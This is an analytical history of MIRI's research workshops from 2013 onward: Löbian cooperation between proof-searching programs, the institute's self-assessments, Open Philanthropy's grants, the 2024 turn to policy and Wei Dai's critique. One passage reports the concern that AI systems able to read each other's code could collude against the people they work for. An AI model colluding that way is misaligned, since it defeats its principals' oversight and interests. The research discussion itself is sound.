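2. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of A and a proof of B. By the first step, both programs would then cooperate. Arithmetic can therefore prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Löb's theorem applies to any statement of this form, so arithmetic also proves "A and B" itself.
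4. The proofs that the two programs are looking for therefore exist. Each program finds one and cooperates.

Löb's theorem, which prevents an AI from trusting its successor, here lets two programs trust each other. The outcome depends on how the programs use their proofs. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same four steps would lead both to defect.

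FairBot cooperates only when it has proof that the other program will too, so no opponent can exploit it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could gain by defecting. Barasz and his co-authors therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against the program that always cooperates. The researchers also looked for a sense in which some program of this type could be the best possible, but found serious obstacles to each natural definition.

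Before the April workshop, Vladimir Slepnev, who attended the September one, had proved in an unpublished draft that FairBots cooperate, as the paper acknowledges. LaVictoire had also worked on the problem before April. The April workshop's participants built on this work to produce a general theory of such programs.

FairBot as described may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch, who attended the April and July workshops, later proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two programs with a large enough search limit still cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalized the bounded theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. How large the limit must be is still an open question, which Levine (2026) offers as a first problem for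 mathematicians in *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to recruit them. Levine also points out that AI systems able to read each other's code could use that transparency to collude against the people they work for.

### Who came

Thirty-five researchers took part in the 2013 workshops, and seven more people came only for the first day of one. Fifteen of the 35 had PhDs, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held faculty posts. The rest were mostly graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers, almost all under 30 and with few publications. MIRI had argued in its April post that mathematics would attract established researchers, but judging by these figures, it mainly attracted people early in their careers.

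Some workshop participants were also critics. Steinhardt attended in April, six months before he argued with Yudkowsky about the institute's strategy. Wei Dai, who had asked that summer why MIRI held no workshops on strategy, attended the September workshop on decision theory.

Between June and the end of the year, the institute received 227 serious applications to its workshops. It had judged 60 of them promising and still had 47 to process. Twenty-three of the promising applicants attended a workshop, and the institute had had little or no earlier contact with about half of these attendees. First-time participants gave a median answer of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how happy they were to have come.

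The institute apparently had more trouble getting participants to return. According to its own lists, 21 of the 35 attended only one workshop in 2013, though for some of them that was the December workshop, the last of the year. Only Yudkowsky attended all five, and Fallenstein attended four.

### What the year amounted to

Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had made about as much "public-facing" progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in 2000–2012 combined, and possibly more. He called this a subjective impression, based on a comparison of publications. For the earlier period he counted a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. That output was easy to match, as he partly recognised when he wrote that the result was not particularly surprising, because 2013 was the first year the institute had tried to produce such work for the public.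 He also thought that if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than the institute and its workshops made that year.

The publication count also makes 2013 look more productive than it was. In its review of 2014, MIRI counted ten technical papers and reports for 2013 and acknowledged that seven were the "uncommonly short" ones from the December workshop. The other three were the truth paper, the tiling paper, and a comparison of decision theories by Alex Altair, then on the staff. The truth paper's central result dates from November 2012, and Altair's paper restated a known problem more formally. The ten exclude the cooperation paper, which MIRI counted towards 2014.

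The workshops aimed to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to the problems, and make progress on them. Muehlhauser thought they had succeeded at all three, but he was disappointed that the introductions had not led to more independent work. He thought experienced researchers would have known more of the related results and been better at writing up their own for peer review. The most common complaints from the strong researchers he hoped to work with were that the institute's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

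Another of Muehlhauser's lessons counts against the April argument that a mathematician could usefully work on these problems without caring about AI. He still believed that academics could do much of the research under other names, and he had found earlier related work on every problem Yudkowsky had described. But he now wrote that people not thinking about Friendly AI could work all day on something very close to it that had "no discernable value to FAI theory". The people who had contributed most by far were thinking about Friendly AI explicitly. If that is right, academic interest in the mathematics was less useful to MIRI than the April post implied, unless it also led researchers to care about the purpose of the work.

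### The change of method in 2014

By mid-2014 the institute had concluded that newcomers struggled to contribute at research workshops. They needed better tutorials and more time with the problems, according to MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). The institute therefore separated teaching from research. It held only one research workshop that year, in May, and all nine participants had attended earlier ones.

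MIRI also funded independently organised workshops on its research problems through a programme called MIRIx. By early 2015 the programme had 14 active groups around the world, and about 85 people had attended at least one session. The output could be modest. After one workshop in August 2014, a participant published a blog post on how Christiano's probabilistic logic relates to Löb's theorem. Still, this was the sort of independent follow-up that Muehlhauser had found lacking the year before.

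The institute also wrote a guide to its research and an overview of its technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Until then, newcomers had to piece the programme together from blog posts, drafts and conversation. In the summer of 2015, the institute added six three-day introductory workshops, each on a single topic from the agenda.

MIRI also began to hire from the workshops. Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined as full-time researchers in April 2014. Until then, Yudkowsky had been the only one. Soares had prepared for his workshop by studying textbooks from a list of recommended courses on MIRI's website, and Muehlhauser thought Soares could not have attended without it. These hires are the best evidence that the April 2013 plan worked as intended, since MIRI had said it would use workshops to learn whom to hire before committing to salaries.

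Funding also made a difference. It had been somewhat short in April 2013, but later that year Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had not given before, donated about $525,000, roughly two-fifths of the year's contributions. Muehlhauser wrote that the gift had let the research programme "jump forward more quickly" than he had planned. The institute found people to hire through the workshops, but without McCaleb's gift it might well have hired them later. Even so, Muehlhauser judged that the programme had grown less in 2014 than he had aimed for, mostly because the institute had too few staff to start new recruitment efforts.

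## How the shift was judged afterwards

### The institute's own reviews

In January 2014, nine months after announcing that MIRI would do less outreach, Muehlhauser reviewed the little it had done in 2013. He called the new website clearly worthwhile and guessed that two cheaply produced ebooks had been worth the money. Social media and two local events had helped the institute keep in touch with existing supporters. He saw much less evidence that direct outreach was winning over new people. Talks at a summit for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, had brought in some donations. But he had no specific evidence yet that talks at universities and technology companies had done more than maintain old contacts. He thought conversations about superintelligence at networking events had produced "negligible value" because people new to the subject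 knew too few of the background ideas to understand the argument.

Indirect outreach looked much better. The institute paid Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel that teaches scientific reasoning through its plot. It also gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters.

Muehlhauser had two measures of the novel's effect. When he saw someone do something useful for MIRI for the first time, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had first come across MIRI. The novel had become the most common answer, followed by the Sequences. The second measure was visits to chapter 17 on the website, where readers of the paperback would go for more because it stops in the middle of that chapter. Chapter 17 had more visits than any other chapter except the first ten and the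 newest ones, and Muehlhauser guessed that the paperback was sending 100 to 400 people a month to the site.

The web traffic shows that people kept reading, but not that any of them helped MIRI. The answers about first contact are better evidence, because people could just as easily have named the Singularity Summit, which came third at best. But Muehlhauser asked only people who had already done something useful, and he gave no numbers.

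He acknowledged this weakness openly in MIRI's review of its 2013 operations, writing that the institute had found no quantitative measures that tracked what it cared about reasonably well. He explained that its goals were hard to measure and that improvements to payroll, databases and other systems had used up the executives' time. He had also set no deadlines for developing measures because the task felt too abstract. This was a serious gap because the April post had justified small workshops as quick, cheap tests of what worked, and those tests were of limited use if MIRI could not tell whether it had succeeded.

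Muehlhauser nonetheless wrote in June 2014, in MIRI's mid-year plan, that the institute had "tested and validated" its new focus and that it was time to scale. He gave three grounds:

- The institute had made progress on many fronts and did not feel close to exhausting what more researchers could do, so the technical agenda was "highly tractable".
- FHI, CSER and the new Future of Life Institute (FLI) had succeeded at public outreach, partly because of their university affiliations and impressive advisory boards.
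- MIRI had heard that AI researchers were starting to ask what technical work they and their students could do. Muehlhauser credited the other groups' outreach, and conversations that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had been having at conferences.

The point about outreach is the best supported, because outsiders could check it and the April post had predicted it. The claim about tractability rests on the institute's opinion of its own results, and having plenty left to prove does not show progress toward a safe AI. The interest from AI researchers was reported second-hand, and wanting a technical agenda did not mean they would want MIRI's.

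Public attention grew enormously in 2014, "due mostly to the efforts of others", as Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review of that year. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk discussed the subject in the media. CSER and FLI also did substantial outreach, while MIRI's declined. A few more talks by MIRI probably wouldn't have made much difference, so on this point the 2013 decision looks right for its time.

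Some time after a further round of hiring in 2015, a staff member estimated that MIRI was spending about six hours on research for every hour of outreach, and that total outreach was probably rising again after the earlier cut. More of it now went into talking to AI groups and preparing research collaborations.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Until 2016, most judgments of the research came from people who had chosen it or were doing it. Open Philanthropy then did a much more thorough outside review to decide how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. All five were in "agent foundations", the institute's new name for the research it had made its focus in 2013.

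Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research they might fund. Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its outside reviewer. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They also strongly agreed that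 the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which looks much more likely now than it did in 2016.

There are several reasons to treat Open Philanthropy's review with caution. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative, and some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable. It had asked for a selection of work that favoured newer staff and wanted to avoid older work that Christiano, one of its advisers, might have co-written. The reviewers therefore assessed what the 2013 shift had led to, not the results of the 2013 workshops. Some of them also already knew the argument. Steinhardt and Amodei, two of the other advisers, had challenged Yudkowsky at the October 2013 meeting, and Karnofsky, who had called that meeting, was one of the decision-makers. Christiano, who had thought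 about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If the prediction was right, their reaction is weaker evidence of the research's quality. But the prediction is hard to reconcile with the April 2013 argument that outside mathematicians could take up such work quickly. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia, and that its undiplomatic manner had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the subject.

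Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but it recommended a single grant of $500,000. Its reasons for the grant included uncertainty about its own verdict, the value of having more researchers with unusual approaches, and MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. Part of the money also compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

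A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years. The main change was that an outstanding machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, had reviewed one of the five results, "logical induction", very positively. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved and improves those probabilities over time, so it continues the work on probability and logic from the 2013 workshops. Open Philanthropy also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several other grants in the field.

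Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but the organisation now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This modest claim depended heavily on one reviewer.

Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million over two years. In 2020, it recommended another $7.7 million, saying that it saw the pros and cons much as before and had set the amount by combining a committee's judgments. MIRI (2020) expected the funder's support to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. The four grants total about $14.6 million, although Open Philanthropy never became convinced of MIRI's research.

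### New directions, and a failure

In 2017, MIRI began a more engineering-heavy programme alongside agent foundations. It wanted new foundations for AI whose reasoning people could follow, and it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. In 2018, it decided to keep most of its new results private by default. Academics would not see the private results, so academic traction, a main reason for choosing mathematics in 2013, could hardly guide that research.

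In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They had been looking for a practical basis for safe AI that did not depend on the usual kind of machine learning, which trains a system by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Soares did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had done the work badly. They gave up partly because progress seemed too slow for the time left before very powerful AI arrived.

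Soares was writing about the 2017 programme, not the mathematics of 2013. A staff member later confirmed that MIRI was still pursuing agent foundations. MIRI chose two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" is a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" is about reasoning when the truth may not match any hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

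### The reversal of 2024

In January 2024, Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The institute now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called broad public communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority".

Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because some of the staff found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. The second was that the public and policymakers had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* in March 2023 had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from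 AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon had also attended a Senate forum where the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. He still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

This reversed both 2013 reasons for doing less outreach. Muehlhauser had doubted that more outreach would add much, and he had expected university institutes to do it better. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) argued that few scientists were candidly explaining the danger to policymakers or the public, and that the institute was well placed to do so. The reversal does not show that the earlier decision was a mistake. In 2013, the institute mainly needed researchers and found that strangers could not follow its argument. Ten years later, it needed political support, and millions of people had used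 a chatbot.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was the institute's greater comparative advantage in the longer run. She wanted more empirical research and more work on safety standards, aimed at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies. She expected this to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Muehlhauser had also appealed to comparative advantage in 2013, but to argue for theory.

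The institute parted ways with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from such work in the time available. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided to separate completely. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the process leading to this decision, and by August he had not found new funding. He continued the research anyway, and his 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport on agents that trust their successors returns to the problem the workshops had begun with.

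One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was surprised that an organisation calling for a pause would not sponsor research to use the extra time. The objection is fair, because MIRI's stated reason for losing interest in such research was that results came too slowly, and they would no longer have to come quickly if AI development stopped for decades.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which MIRI had relied on in 2013 to take over much of its outreach and strategic research, had already closed despite the university prestige that Muehlhauser had cited that year. According to FHI's closing statement, its faculty at Oxford stopped it from raising money and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024.

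MIRI's position has since become firmer. Late in 2024, it wrote that its own alignment research and the wider field's had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". That judgment covers agent foundations, unlike the one from 2020. In May 2026, MIRI wrote that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe", and it supports an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, reported six new papers by its technical governance team. MIRI has also started a channel for AI news and analysis, and in October it updated a memo collecting evidence that China is willing to cooperate on governing AI. At the end of 2025, MIRI said it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

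### Hindsight in 2025

In December 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. In the online discussion, a potential donor asked for a list of its recent outputs and what they had cost. An employee, speaking personally, replied that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time". He wrote that the team had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He also thought the later research push had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

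He gave no examples. When the donor asked how MIRI could tell that a project had succeeded, he said he could offer little that would help an outsider judge future projects. MIRI prefers donors who will back a range of long shots without a detailed justification for each. That may be a sensible way to fund speculative research, but outsiders still face the problem Muehlhauser described in 2013.

Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky had once expected other methods to beat deep learning, and had never explained why he kept his conclusions after deep learning succeeded. This commenter later admitted to misremembering important details of old exchanges with Yudkowsky, and someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky had rejected traditional symbolic AI as early as 2008. The employee replied that the type of system had never mattered to the argument, because any sufficiently powerful AI would be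 very hard to make safe.

That may be a good defence of MIRI's warnings, but it is a weaker defence of its research. Even if the danger is the same for every kind of AI, a theorem about agents that search for proofs does not automatically apply to a neural network. Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised this problem in 2016.

### The plan to build a Friendly AI

Wei Dai, who had argued with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about strategy in 2013, reopened the debate in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He expected defenders of MIRI's old plan to say that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so it was worth a try. He argued that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy, and that people could have seen this at the time:

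- MIRI would have relied on its own new and controversial views about the nature of morality.
- A small team could not expect to find every hidden safety problem, so it could never be justifiably confident enough to switch the AI on. A careful team would never have done so, which made the plan pointless, and a team that did would have been reckless.
- Success would have given a small group the power to transform or destroy the world.
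- Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it.
- The plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and it made calls for a pause harder to hear.

One reply, which its writer called a quarter devil's advocacy, addressed Wei Dai's last objection by separating MIRI's attempt to build an AI from its public warnings about AI. Wei Dai's evidence was that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had learned of the idea of general AI from a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor. The talk and the introduction could have had the same effects even if MIRI had never planned to build an AI. The writer thought Wei Dai's other objections would apply to anyone who built superintelligence, and that Wei Dai therefore had to compare MIRI's plan with a realistic alternative.

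Wei Dai instead proposed delaying AI while finding ways to produce more geniuses, who could then work on the problem. The same writer doubted that this would help, because most of today's geniuses do not work on safety, and having more of them would probably also speed up dangerous AI.

Another reader, who had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, questioned whether this had been the institute's main plan. He remembered a plan to make technical progress, build a public research field and help decision-makers think more clearly. After rereading the old discussions, he accepted that there had been a real debate about simply building the AI. Wei Dai had removed the phrase "to take over the world" from his description of the plan. The record supports his description of Yudkowsky's plan, but less so that of the institute as a whole, whose 2013 bylaws provided for building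 an AI only "as necessary".

A third participant argued that a team could try to solve the problem and simply not build the AI if it failed. Wei Dai doubted that a small, secretive team could tell whether it had failed. Cryptographers have published security proofs that their whole field was free to check, and experts have still found wrong assumptions in them years later. MIRI did give up the research it had begun in 2017 after losing confidence in it, which counts in its favour. But it never had a design that seemed to work, so it never faced the temptation that worried Wei Dai.

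Wei Dai was criticizing a broader plan than the one MIRI chose in April 2013. Muehlhauser decided to spend MIRI's research budget on mathematics that it could publish and others could use, which did not commit the institute to building anything. Four of Wei Dai's five objections concern what happens when a small group builds and launches a superintelligence. They seriously weaken Yudkowsky's reason for doing the mathematics, which was to prepare for such a project, but they mostly don't apply to Muehlhauser's reasons.

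Wei Dai's older worry that the mathematics might help careless developers applies to the April decision, but the later course of AI makes it less serious. DeepMind's technical research went in a very different direction from MIRI's, and today's leading systems came out of deep learning. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that agent foundations work would make AI safer because it was so different from deep learning. The same difference makes it unlikely that the theorems helped anyone build a dangerous AI sooner.
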